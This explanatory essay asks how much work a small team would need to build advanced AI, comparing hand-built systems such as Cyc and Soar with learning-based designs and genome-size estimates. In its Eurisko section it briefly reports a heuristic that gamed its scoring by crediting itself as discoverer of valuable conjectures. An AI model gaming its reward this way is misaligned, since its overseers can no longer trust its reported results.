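# Could a small team build advanced AI? How system design affects the work required

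## What a small team would have to supply

The work needed to build an artificial intelligence (AI) at least as capable as a person depends heavily on its design. One possible design is a huge collection of specialised programs and recorded facts, each of which somebody has to write, check and fit to the others. Another is a fairly short program that learns nearly everything it knows from text, images or its own trial and error. If only the first design can work, building advanced AI will take large organisations many years, but a few dozen people might be able to write the learning program if that design works, perhaps with little warning to anyone else.

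In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing made an early estimate of the work needed to program a machine that could pass for a person in typed conversation. He guessed that the machine would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage, and he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people would take fifty years, or 3,000 person-years, provided they threw nothing away. The estimate leaves out the time for finding mistakes and assumes that the sixty people know what to write. Even so, Turing wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a program that imitates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain has "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that a programmer could write the mechanism and education could supply the rest.

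Turing's sixty programmers would have produced a hand-built system, an AI whose abilities come mainly from many specialised modules and knowledge that people design and enter. His child machine would be a general-principle system, whose abilities come mainly from a few learning rules applied to data or experience. Many designs lie in between. Turing noted that a builder could keep the child machine as simple as possible or give it a complete system of logic at the start, and he left the choice open.

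### Terms

A system's architecture is its general design: its parts, how they connect and how they learn. Its content is the particular knowledge and skills it holds, whether somebody typed them in or the system learned them. For example, a surgeon and a carpenter have much the same mental architecture but rather different content.

Training is how a learning system acquires content. In a neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all leading AI today, the content is stored in a very large set of numbers that determine the strength of the links between simple units. A computer repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures its errors and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the errors. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. A large language model (LLM)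 is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions, reason and act. Under the definitions above, an LLM is a general-principle system, although people also do a good deal of work on its data and the software around it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can learn and do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work, but definitions differ in how much they require. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured by a test of ten equally weighted groups of mental abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% on that test and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes requires more in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), where he says an AGI should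 be able to found a company and bring it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help. A team would have less to build to meet the first definition than the second, so some disagreements about the work required are partly disagreements about what counts as AGI.

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in essentially every intellectual field. Official American documents now also use the word for quite ordinary software, because a presidential order of September 2026 directed departments to write "superintelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

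Here, a small team means up to about 50 people, however much money or computing power they have. A person-year is the work one person does in a year.

### Four different feats

The claim that a small team could build advanced AI could mean any of four things, and evidence about one can be poor evidence about another.

One person with very little equipment might discover the key idea, the principle that makes the system possible. John McCarthy, who gave the field of AI its name, joked in 1978 that it still needed five Faradays, two Maxwells, 1.7 Einsteins and three-tenths of the money for a Manhattan Project, as Guillén Torres quotes him in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*. The physicists stand for discovery, and the fraction of a Manhattan Project stands for large-scale engineering. A small group could conceivably include people able to make the discoveries but still lack the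 resources for the engineering.

To build the system first, a small team would have to supply the idea and everything else the system needs, and finish before rivals who may have a hundred times the staff. A team that would succeed in fifteen years won't be first if someone else succeeds in five.

Copying a system is usually easier than inventing it. Imitators know that the system can work, often know roughly how, and avoid the inventors' dead ends. A project that took its inventors thousands of person-years might take imitators far fewer, so a small team's success at copying a system would not show that a small team could have invented it.

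A team with few people but billions of dollars is small only in headcount. Thirty engineers who rent a giant data centre rely on people at other organisations to make the chips, run the building and prepare the data. Such a team also needs investors and is fairly easy to notice.

Arguments from the simplicity of the brain mainly concern discovery. Arguments over whether progress comes from a few large insights or many small ones do too, but they also concern how far ahead a discoverer would get, and so who is first. The record of projects that entered knowledge by hand, and the staff numbers of companies that make LLMs, are evidence about being first to build. Estimates of training compute help distinguish what a team could do with billions of dollars from what it could do without them. AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could help with all four feats, but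 most clearly with the engineering work of building and copying. Forecasts of a sudden arrival are mostly about the first builder. Copying is the main problem for proposals to monitor or stop AI developers, because a government that restrains one laboratory must still deal with everyone else who has learned the method.

### The inputs

Building advanced AI takes six inputs: knowledge, integration, discovery, staff, compute and AI labour. The system's design changes how much the project relies on each.

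Knowledge is the content of the system. In a hand-built system people have to enter it, and they can easily underestimate how much the system needs. MYCIN, a medical program of 1974, chose treatments for bacterial infections of the blood and did better than practising doctors, as long as its users respected its limits. But as McCarthy (2007) pointed out in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, the program included no concept of a patient, a hospital, death or recovery, so its users had to supply the common sense. A general-principle system gets its knowledge from data or experience, and the team has to obtain a good supply of these.

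Integration is the work of making the parts of a system function together. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a book about managing large software projects, Frederick Brooks recommended giving a third of the schedule to planning, a sixth to writing code and half to testing, with half of the testing time reserved for the complete system. Integration takes more work when a design has thousands of interacting modules, and a design with few parts might avoid much of that work.

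Discovery is finding out what nobody yet knows, such as which learning rule works. Turing did not expect the first child machine to be good. He thought the experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, and try another.

The size of a team's staff depends on who is counted. Brooks's main example was OS/360, the operating system IBM wrote for its computers in the 1960s. More than 1,000 people worked on it at the peak, including writers, machine operators, clerks and secretaries. A modern team can buy many of those services from outside, so its headcount can leave out people who do some of the work.

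Compute is the computing power used for experiments before the main training run, for the training itself, and for running the finished system. AI labour is work that existing AI systems do for the team, such as writing code or checking results. It doesn't increase the headcount, but it costs money and uses compute of its own.

A team with enough money can rent chips and AI labour quickly, and hire people and gather data more slowly. It has no similarly reliable way to get a particular discovery by a particular date.

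### A simple estimate of the time, and its limits

If somebody knows how much work remains, a rough estimate of the time is easy:

years needed ≈ person-years of work ÷ (people × productivity multiplier)

The productivity multiplier is the number of ordinary workers it would take to match one team member's output. It is 1 for ordinary workers, and talent, good tools or AI labour can raise it. Twenty ordinary workers would need 2,000 ÷ 20 = 100 years to do 2,000 person-years of work, but a year and a half to do 30 person-years.

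Brooks tested the idea that a small, sharp team beats a large one by estimating how long such a team would need to build OS/360, which took about 5,000 person-years. He imagined ten people, each seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer, and allowed another factor of seven because a small group wastes less effort on communication. Even with these factors, which he meant as generous upper bounds, the team would need 5,000 ÷ (10 × 7 × 7), or about ten years. Brooks concluded that a small team is too slow for really big systems.

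For a team of 20, the time varies with the multiplier like this:

| Work to be done | Multiplier 1 | Multiplier 10 | Multiplier 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 person-years | 18 months | 8 weeks | 11 days |
| 2,000 person-years | 100 years | 10 years | 2 years |
| 3,000 person-years (Turing's figure) | 150 years | 15 years | 3 years |
| 5,000 person-years (OS/360) | 250 years | 25 years | 5 years |

Thirty person-years is the top of Byrnes's guessed range for getting from a new kind of AI's first impressive results to superintelligence. Most of the discovery is over before that stretch begins. The table shows how much the answer depends on the multiplier. If the work takes 2,000 person-years, a team of twenty can finish within five years only if each person does the work of twenty.

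The eleven-day estimate is not credible, however, because some work cannot be divided among people. *The Mythical Man-Month* compares such tasks to pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it. Finding software faults must often be done in sequence too, since one fault can hide the next. Similarly, a large neural network training run can take weeks or months, and the team may need its results before planning another. A better estimate is therefore the formula's answer or the time needed for the longest chain of sequential steps, whichever is longer.

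Adding people also adds communication work. If every part of a job must be separately coordinated with every other part, *n* workers form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that need to coordinate, which is 190 pairs for 20 people and nearly half a million for 1,000. Newcomers also need training. Brooks gave the example of three programmers with a four-month task who take two months to finish the first month's work. Their manager adds two people, one of the original three spends a month training them, and the project ends up as late as if nobody had been added. Brooks's Law states that "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later," though Brooks called this an outrageous oversimplification.

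This helps small teams modestly, because a rival with fifty times as many people will not work fifty times as fast. But it does not shorten the small team's own schedule. Brooks wondered whether a product that took ten years to build would still interest anyone when it was finished, and a team that wants to be first with advanced AI has even more reason to worry about how long its work will take.

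A deeper problem with the formula is that nobody can estimate the person-years a discovery will take, because nobody knows beforehand how large the discovery is. McCarthy himself, according to a later account cited by Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. In 2007 he wrote that a few people still expected to reach human-level intelligence by writing large numbers of programs and assembling vast stores of facts, but that most researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary, so no one could predict the date. Some AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s had also expected that understanding great chess would mean understanding the core of human thought. Programs did reach grandmaster level, but largely by examining enormous numbers of positions, which did little to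 explain how people think.

The length of a solution also does not measure how much work it takes to find. Byrnes made this point in 2025 with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had a million-dollar prize on it. He argued that its long resistance to proof did not prove that the solution must be intricate, and added that many proofs that look elegant in hindsight took a great deal of work to discover. The formula is useful for work that people already know how to do. For work that still depends on a discovery, it can only show what would follow if that discovery took an assumed amount of work.

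### Who has disputed the question

Much of the argument since 2000 has taken place on blogs, where the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it in 2008. They debated it again before an audience in 2011, as Hanson (2011) recounts in *Debating Yudkowsky*. Hanson later discussed it with Holden Karnofsky and Alexander Berger in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016*. In 2021 Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano debated the related question of how abruptly AI would improve. Jacob Cannell, in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, and Byrnes both argue for a few general principles. The roboticist Rodney Brooks tends to believe that human-level AI will need a hundred years or more of concerted effort. Byrnes estimated in 2025 that more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance saw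 LLMs as being on a smooth path to superintelligence, a view he does not share.

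## Systems assembled by hand: coded knowledge and specialised modules

The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat spent nearly forty years on the largest attempt so far to give a machine common sense by entering the knowledge by hand. He began after writing two programs that made discoveries on their own for a while and then stopped finding new ones.

### Eurisko

Lenat wrote AM (Automated Mathematician) for his 1976 doctoral thesis. He gave it 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for deciding what to try next. One heuristic was to look for a slightly looser concept if AM found very few examples of the current one. AM scored each possible task by how promising it looked and always did the highest-scoring one. It reached the natural numbers, the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes) this way.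 Lenat had to recognise and name these results, and AM's later work drifted into dull arithmetic.

Lenat concluded that AM had stalled because it could invent concepts but not heuristics. His next program, Eurisko, could also study, alter and create heuristics. Each heuristic had a score, and Eurisko used the high-scoring ones more often. When a new heuristic did well, the score of the heuristic that had produced it went up too.

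In 1981 Lenat entered Eurisko in a tournament of the game Traveller, whose players design fleets of up to 100 warships within a fixed budget. Each ship had about 50 adjustable features, so there were far too many combinations to test. Eurisko ran mock battles overnight, and each morning Lenat deleted bad heuristics and added others. Most opponents brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko won with 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with many small weapons. It won again in 1982, after the organisers changed the rules.

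Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 victory and the program 40%. Eurisko needed supervision. For example, one of its heuristics reached nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture turned up. Eurisko eventually stopped making progress, as AM had, because heuristics for making heuristics also lost their usefulness after about a dozen applications. Lenat never published the source code of either program, so other researchers could not check how much of the work was his.

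He thought people can keep learning because they know many ordinary things and can draw analogies between them. For example, a doctor can think of surrounding an infection as an army surrounds an enemy, which a program that knows nothing about armies could not do. On this view, programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. His remedy was to give a program a large stock of everyday knowledge by hand, after which it would be able to learn the rest itself.

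### How Cyc works

Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984. His staff at first planned to encode encyclopedia articles, but soon decided to encode what encyclopedia writers assume every reader knows. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives some examples: people must be awake to eat; you can usually see someone's nose but not their heart; and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

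Cyc's staff write each assertion in a logical language. Suppose they have entered that Socrates is a human and that, for any X, if X is a human then X is mortal. When a user asks whether Socrates is mortal, Cyc looks for a rule whose conclusion matches the question, puts Socrates in place of X, and checks whether Socrates is a human. If that fact were not in the knowledge base, Cyc would look for a rule that would establish it, and would keep working backwards until it reached known facts or stopped without an answer. When it finds an answer, it can display the steps as a justification.

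Choosing how to represent knowledge takes much of the effort. Cyc represents an act of giving as an object, to which staff attach a giver, a receiver, a gift, a date and any other details. If they instead recorded "John gave Mary a book" as a relation between John, Mary and the book, they would have nowhere to put "last August" or "in the library". Most assertions also have exceptions. People can usually see someone's nose but not their heart, yet nobody can see a nose in total darkness, and a surgeon can see a heart while operating on it. Cyc therefore treats most assertions as true by default and files each one under one or more contexts, which state the assumptions it depends on.

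A general-purpose method of inference was too slow to draw conclusions from so many assertions, so the staff also had to write specialised inference programs by hand for particular kinds of question. Cyc had two kinds of representation with their own programs in 1986, 20 by 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. Cyc often failed to answer a question in time, and staff would then ask a human expert for the shortcut and write it in. By 2007 they had noticed that the system ran faster with its most general inference program switched off. Lenat had expected the content to be the large job, but the architecture also became a large collection of hand-built programs.

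### The knowledge pump

Lenat compared the plan to priming a pump. People would enter knowledge by hand until Cyc had enough to read ordinary text, after which it would learn faster and faster. In 1985 his team estimated that encoding about 30,000 encyclopedia articles would take 150 person-years, at roughly a person-day per paragraph. The date by which Cyc was expected to start learning from text kept changing.

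| Year | Assertions in Cyc | What Lenat expected or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | about 1 million | Reading would overtake hand entry at about 10 million facts, in 1994 or 1995 |
| 1995 | about 1 million, largely re-entered in a new logical language | Reading and machine learning would take off within ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million | 100 million assertions by 2007, about as many as a typical person knows |
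| 2015 | 15 million | The pump was 95% primed |
| 2023 | about 30 million | Staff still checked each new assertion by hand |

Liu's 2025 essay *Cyc*, the best history of the project, draws on archives, talks and news reports. It puts the total at 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. A team of fifty would need forty years to do that much work. At the project's average rate of 15,000 assertions per person-year, they would need more than a century to enter the 100 million assertions that Lenat once thought a typical person knows. Liu estimates that the cost per assertion fell about sevenfold after 2015, but perhaps only because many later entries were business rules that clients had already written down.

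Cyc found paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, to find patients suitable for clinical studies. Doctors could enter requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", a kind of heart operation. Lenat later said that the clinic's work had required about 120,000 new assertions, and that 95% of the assertions Cyc used in its answers were already in the system before the project. If so, much of Cyc's general knowledge was reusable. But in an earlier version of the system, doctors had to phrase their questions in a restricted way and then choose among Cyc's suggested readings of them, so that version was still far from being able to read medical journals.

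It is hard to say how much more Cyc can do. Its developer, Cycorp, never entered it in public tests, and in 2015 the researchers Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who are sympathetic to logical methods, complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation. Some former employees have written online that much of the output in client projects came from algorithms that programmers wrote for each project. Cycorp has sold such work for decades, but this is weak evidence that Cyc's common-sense knowledge produced the results.

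### Hanson's defence

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and that Lenat had then begun wasting his life on Cyc. Hanson replied in *I Heart CYC*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that anyone who admires Eurisko that much should take seriously the lesson Lenat drew from it, which Hanson summarised as "architecture is overrated". On this view, earlier researchers should have pooled their knowledge instead of repeatedly starting from scratch. Hanson accepted that people could object to many of Cyc's choices, such as its logical language, its secrecy and its focus on answering questions over acting, but he thought any project of this size would attract such disputes. He wrote that no other knowledge base came near Cyc in size, scope and integration, and he expected serious AI projects to import its contents.

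He also concluded that if content matters much more than architecture, no one, including a small team, is likely to get far ahead of everyone else by finding a better one. Cyc seemed to hold only a small fraction of common sense after more than twenty years, so he saw little reason to expect human-level AI soon.

Yudkowsky had replied to Hanson with little more than a list of earlier essays. Hanson took three relevant points from them: mathematical methods based on probability had done better than improvised systems of logic, a system that can generate facts from general principles is better than one that needs people to enter each fact, and human words depend on a great deal of hidden mental machinery. A database may contain the assertion that noses are visible without having anything like the ability to see one. Hanson doubted that Lenat's group would disagree with any of this. That answer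 seems to pass over the second point too quickly, because a system that can generate most of its own facts needs far fewer entries, and the number of entries made Cyc so expensive.

In the comments under his post, Hanson predicted that AI able to use Cyc's contents should be feasible well before AI able to use ordinary human writing. But LLMs learned from ordinary writing, and their developers did not need to wait for a machine that could use Cyc. Lenat had argued that statistics could not settle whether "they" means the police or the demonstrators in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". LLMs, which learn from statistical patterns in text, now handle such sentences routinely. In his last paper, written with Marcus in 2023, Lenat considered ChatGPT often better than Cyc at understanding English.

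So Lenat and Hanson were right that a capable system needs an enormous amount of content, but people did not have to enter it by hand. Some researchers still want a hand-checked store of knowledge for other reasons. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and 30 others, 2025) called for a new general-purpose resource reminiscent of Cyc. Such a store could be useful to an AI that had learned to read without it.

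### Designs with many specialised parts

Lenat believed that intelligence requires no undiscovered, sophisticated control structure. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, took nearly the opposite position, placing most of the difficulty in the architecture. He described intelligence as "the complex expression of a complex set of principles" and the mind as a system of interdependent parts, each specialised for an internal job. He compared such parts to the heart, which supplies the rest of the body with oxygen. It makes no sense to ask how much less efficient an animal would be without a heart, because it would be dead. His design had five levels: code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

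Yudkowsky blamed much of AI's past failure on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle, such as logic or parallel processing, would explain everything about intelligence. He expected the mind's machinery to be complicated and common to all humans. If an eye needed five genes, each carried independently by a fifth of the population, only one person in 3,125 would have a working eye. Complicated organs therefore have to be nearly universal in a species. He thought AI builders should study the mental machinery people share and largely ignore the small differences that make one person cleverer than another.

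If Yudkowsky was right, a small team would have to get many parts right before any of them was much use. But he also argued that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead and design primitive versions of all the parts to fit together from the start, and that even a primitive general intelligence could then help to improve itself. His case is weakest where it infers how engineers must build an AI from how evolution built the brain, and he himself called evolution a "dangerous template". LLMs are now evidence against the strong version of his view. Training produced abilities in grammar, arithmetic and translation in a single network, which may well contain specialised parts, but developers did not have to design those parts individually.

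Soar is a working cognitive architecture with specialised parts. A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories and processes meant to support any task. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created the first version of Soar in 1982, according to *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019). *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes its parts. Working memory holds the current situation and goals, procedural memory holds if-then rules about what to do, and declarative memory holds facts and past experiences. Perception and motor modules connect the system to the world.

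On each cycle, rules that match the contents of working memory propose possible actions, known as operators, and other rules evaluate them. Soar selects one operator and applies it, which changes working memory and starts the next cycle. If the rules don't determine which operator to select, Soar reaches an impasse. It then treats resolving the impasse as a smaller problem and works on it with the same cycle. When it succeeds, it saves the result as a new rule so that it avoids the same impasse in future.

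Soar has no separate module for planning or language. Laird expects these abilities to come from long sequences of the basic cycle, so the architecture stays small and most of the work goes into writing rules for each task. The best-known example is TacAir-Soar, a simulated military pilot under development since 1992. According to its developer, SoarTech, it flew all the American fixed-wing aircraft in a 1997 training exercise for 48 hours without a break. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) describes the innovation as "primarily a matter of scale and integration". The rules covered most of the missions such aircraft fly, but an unrelated task, such as running a shop, would need different rules.

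No cognitive architecture has been widely used commercially. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) blame this partly on designs that are far too modular and inefficient, though they are promoting a rival architecture.

### Why combining the parts is expensive

In *AI-GAs*, the AI researcher Jeff Clune (2019) divided the usual route to human-level AI, which he called the manual path, into two phases. Researchers first find the building blocks of intelligence, then work out how to combine them into one machine. Clune observed that nearly everyone in machine learning was working on the first phase. His list of candidate building blocks, which he described as very partial, has nearly sixty entries, from attention mechanisms to planning algorithms. The most ambitious attempts at combination that he cited joined between six and thirteen building blocks.

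Much of the work in assembling a system from modules can come from rechecking how they interact after each revision. Fifty modules form 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 pairs that could interact. If checking a pair takes one working day, checking every pair once would take a manageable five to six person-years. But each time the builders revise a module, they need to recheck its 49 pairings. Revising every module ten times would therefore require 50 × 10 × 49 = 24,500 checks, or more than 110 person-years. Some faults will appear only when three particular modules run together, and fifty modules form 19,600 such trios. The one-day check is an assumption, but the repetition would be a problem at almost any speed.

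Clune's own reasons are probably more important. The same module can work well alongside some modules and badly alongside others, so combining the individually best modules may not produce the best system. Many modules would also be neural networks whose workings are hard to inspect, so if the complete system performs poorly, its builders may have no idea which module to change.

He thought the job would probably need a very large team working for years or decades, something like the Apollo programme. A team that large would face the communication overhead that Brooks described. A project with 200 people has 19,900 pairs who may need to talk, compared with 1,225 for a team of 50. Scientists also lack a career incentive to take on such projects, because rewards usually go to small groups that publish several papers a year.

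Software engineers limit the interactions between modules by designing clean interfaces. If each module deals with the others only through a fixed, documented channel, its builders can ignore what happens inside the rest. Fifty modules have 1,225 possible pairwise interactions. If they are split into five groups of ten, with free interaction within each group and one channel between each pair of groups, the number falls to 235. The same method works for people. Two hundred people need 19,900 pairings if everyone talks to everyone else, but 1,090 if they are split into twenty teams of ten and one spokesperson from each team talks to the other spokespeople.

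The systems described above already do this. Soar's modules share information almost entirely through working memory. Lenat compared Cyc's contexts to the small, solid plates in a suit of armour, which meet at only a few joints. The reply therefore works if thinking divides into parts with similarly few connections and the builders can find those divisions.

*From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.* (Thórisson, 2009) draws on a decade of attempts to build AI systems by hand. The systems built by Thórisson's group at Reykjavik University and its collaborators included software for a humanoid robot that played board games with children and an artificial radio host that learned not to interrupt its guests. Some had more than 80 modules, most of them only a few pages of code, which exchanged messages through shared boards. Clean interfaces can therefore make a system of that size workable.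 But removing a single module broke these systems, and each module depended on the exact data formats of the others, so the architecture could not reorganise itself as it learned. The group's methods made larger systems possible, but Thórisson judged the gain over standard practice to be linear at best.

Yudkowsky's deeper objection was that some abilities do not fit inside a module. Attention has to allocate effort across the whole system, learning has to be able to change any part of it, and analogy has to connect knowledge from any field to any other. Understanding language also requires knowledge from outside language. "The box is in the pen" and "The pen is in the box" have the same grammar, and a reader needs to know the sizes of boxes, writing pens and animal pens to tell what each "pen" means. A language module that relied on a knowledge module to interpret every ambiguous word would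 hardly be separate from it. Even the brain's apparent divisions may be misleading. Yudkowsky cited evidence that an area associated with recognising faces also supports other kinds of fine visual expertise, so an engineer who left it out because the AI did not need to recognise faces could lose a more general ability.

A shared board reduces the number of connections between modules, but a module that uses another's results still depends on what those results mean. Cognition probably divides into modules well enough for useful robots and simulated pilots, but it is unknown whether it divides well enough for AGI. Özkural (2011), in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, left open whether a compact learning system would be enough or whether people would have to design a modular architecture. Fifty people could perhaps maintain fifty modules if they had the right set of interfaces,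 but someone would first have to discover that set.

The design of LLMs also suggests that Clune's second phase may be smaller than he feared. A typical LLM uses perhaps ten of the entries on his list, including attention, skip connections, normalisation and a good optimiser, which is about as many as the combinations he cited in 2019 used. It repeats the same arrangement in layer after layer. An AGI might need more blocks, but the abilities of LLMs have grown much faster than their number of distinct parts.

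### Letting a search design the system

Clune prefers to build an AI-generating algorithm instead, a program that searches for the design of an intelligent system so that people don't have to. His main argument comes from the history of computer vision. Researchers first tried to write the whole system by hand. Then they designed features such as edge detectors and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. From about 2012 they let networks learn everything from the images, and results improved. Clune expected the design of learning systems to be automated in the same way, and by 2019 an automatic search had produced the best network on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test.

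Clune's proposal has three parts: a search for network architectures, a search for learning rules, and the automatic creation of environments for the systems to learn in. He thought the environments would be hardest, and hardly anyone had worked on them. An inner loop trains a candidate system and measures its performance, while an outer loop keeps the promising candidates, varies them and sends the new versions back for training. Evolution produced human minds in roughly this way, so Clune calls this the only approach we can be certain is possible.

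The drawback of this search is the compute it requires. Training 10,000 candidates takes about 10,000 times as much compute as training one. Testing candidates at a small scale reduces the total, but the best small design may not be the best large one. Clune himself called the computation that evolution used "unfathomable".

Blind search would be far worse. Özkural considered a general method that tries every possible program, giving more time to the shorter ones. Finding a solution that takes 400 bits to specify, about as much information as 50 typed characters, would take on the order of 2^400 times as long as running it, which is impossible in the observable universe. In his experiment, a program that reused earlier solutions solved six simple problems in 245 seconds, against 7,150 seconds without reuse. That 29-fold speed-up is useful but tiny compared with 2^400, so a practical search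 has to begin with a lot of good structure, which people have to supply. Clune accepted that researchers might need to provide some of the pieces, such as the types of artificial neuron.

In 2019 he thought, with high uncertainty, that this path was somewhat more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first. It is attractive to a small team because a search needs computing power instead of an Apollo-sized staff. But only a team with a great deal of money could afford the search, unless somebody found a much cheaper way to do it.

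### What LLM agents have kept

Modular design has returned in the software around LLMs. An LLM agent is a program that repeatedly calls a model, carries out the actions the model chooses and gives it the results. The agent may have a web browser, a tool for running code and saved notes from earlier sessions. It may also use several models, with one planning the work and others doing or checking parts of it. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) uses Soar as a guide to such systems, which closely resemble it. The model's current input serves as working memory, saved notes and documents serve as long-term memory, and the program's repeated calls to the model serve as the decision cycle. Some agents also save code they have written and reuse it, much as Soar saves a new rule after an impasse.

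These systems need much less integration than the ones Thórisson built. An agent with a model, a browser, a code tool, a memory and a checker has five main parts and ten possible links between them. The parts can exchange plain language, and an LLM can usually interpret a loosely described tool or an untidy result that would have stopped an older module. The links still fail sometimes. For example, a false note in the memory can mislead the agent weeks later, and a checking model may share the blind spots of the model it checks.

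LLMs can also do some of the knowledge entry that older designs required people to do by hand. In *NL2GenSym* (2025), an LLM turns plain-language descriptions into rules for Soar, the sort of job that took person-years in Lenat's time. A few people can now assemble a capable agent from such parts, but most of its capability comes from the LLM, which they usually get from someone else.

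## Systems built on a few general principles: the argument from the brain

A small team that wanted to build its own learning system, instead of getting an LLM from someone else, would need a learning method that is powerful enough to produce general intelligence and simple enough for a few people to write. The main reason to think such a method exists is that people seem to have one in their heads. The argument has five steps:

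1. Humans have general intelligence.
2. The design of the human brain fits in the human genome, which holds less information than many ordinary programs.
3. Most of the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that does much of the work of perception, language and planning, appears to run one learning procedure.
4. So a short program for general intelligence exists.
5. So a few people could write it.

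The last step is the weakest. A program can be short and still take a very long time to find.

### How much the genome can hold

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, so each position carries two bits. The human genome has about 3 billion positions, and Franz (2015), in *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning*, works out its size:

3,000,000,000 × 2 bits ÷ 8 = 750,000,000 bytes ≈ 715 megabytes

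That fits on a compact disc. It is an upper limit on the size of the inherited instructions for the whole body, and only some of those instructions concern the brain.

The share of the genome that bears on intelligence can only be guessed. Franz quotes a 2008 calculation by Berglas, who counted only the 1.5% of DNA that codes for genes and assumed that a tenth of this was related to intelligence, which leaves about 1.1 megabytes. Berglas then took the 1% of that which differs between humans and chimpanzees and arrived at 11 kilobytes. But a team starting from nothing would also have to supply what humans and chimpanzees share, which includes seeing, moving, remembering and learning.

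The 1.5% is doubtful too, because much of the DNA outside genes controls when and where genes are active, and a growing brain depends heavily on that control. Rands and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, compared the DNA of different mammals and estimated that natural selection preserves about 8.2% of ours. That is about 59 megabytes for the whole body.

In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A* in early 2023, John Carmack, a game programmer who founded an AGI company, estimated the brain's share of the genome at about 40 megabytes. He said one person could write the code for AGI, which would be "a few tens of thousands of lines". He put the Chrome browser at 20 to 30 million lines.

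To compare these figures with the work of writing a program, suppose that a line of code averages 40 characters of one byte each and that a programmer finishes 10,000 lines a year.

| Amount of information | Equivalent code | Work to write it |
|---|---|---|
| 715 MB (the whole genome) | 19 million lines | 1,900 person-years |
| 59 MB (the part that selection preserves) | 1.5 million lines | 150 person-years |
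| 40 MB (Carmack's figure for the brain) | 1 million lines | 100 person-years |
| 1.1 MB (Berglas, before the chimpanzee comparison) | 28,000 lines | 3 person-years |
| 11 KB (Berglas's final figure) | 280 lines | 7 working days |

Carmack's 40 megabytes would be about a million lines of code, so his line count doesn't follow from it. The total would fall to 30,000 only if the brain's instructions were about thirty-five times longer than necessary. Carmack did say that DNA is "not tightly coded", but his better evidence is the length of existing AI programs. He pointed out that the code for GPT-3, an early LLM, and for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is only thousands of lines long, although both depend on large software frameworks that other people wrote.

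Fifty people could write even a million lines of code in about two years, if they knew what to write. The genome bound therefore helps the case for a small team. It suggests that the inherited part of human intelligence is unlikely to be as large as a hand-built system like Cyc, which has 30 million separate assertions.

### What the bound leaves out

DNA has an effect only when a living cell reads it, using thousands of kinds of molecules that are already in place. Physics and chemistry then produce effects that the DNA doesn't have to describe, such as proteins folding into shape and chemicals spreading through the tissue to guide growing nerve fibres. A programmer who wanted the same effects would have to write them out or find a substitute. This omission is probably the least serious, because DNA also encodes most of the cell's molecules, an AI doesn't need to imitate a cell's chemistry,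 and programmers also start with compilers and operating systems that they did not write.

Experience is a much larger omission. A newborn baby has the complete genome but can't found a company or prove a theorem. If one eye sends the brain about ten million bits per second, then over twenty years of sixteen-hour days it sends roughly 500 terabytes, about 700,000 times the size of the genome. This figure doesn't measure what a mind needs, since most of the data is repetitive and people who are blind from birth become just as intelligent, but it shows why limiting the size of the program doesn't limit the size of the finished mind. People also learn from parents, teachers and books, which pass on the results of thousands of years of work. A team would have to find data or experience of comparable value for its own system.

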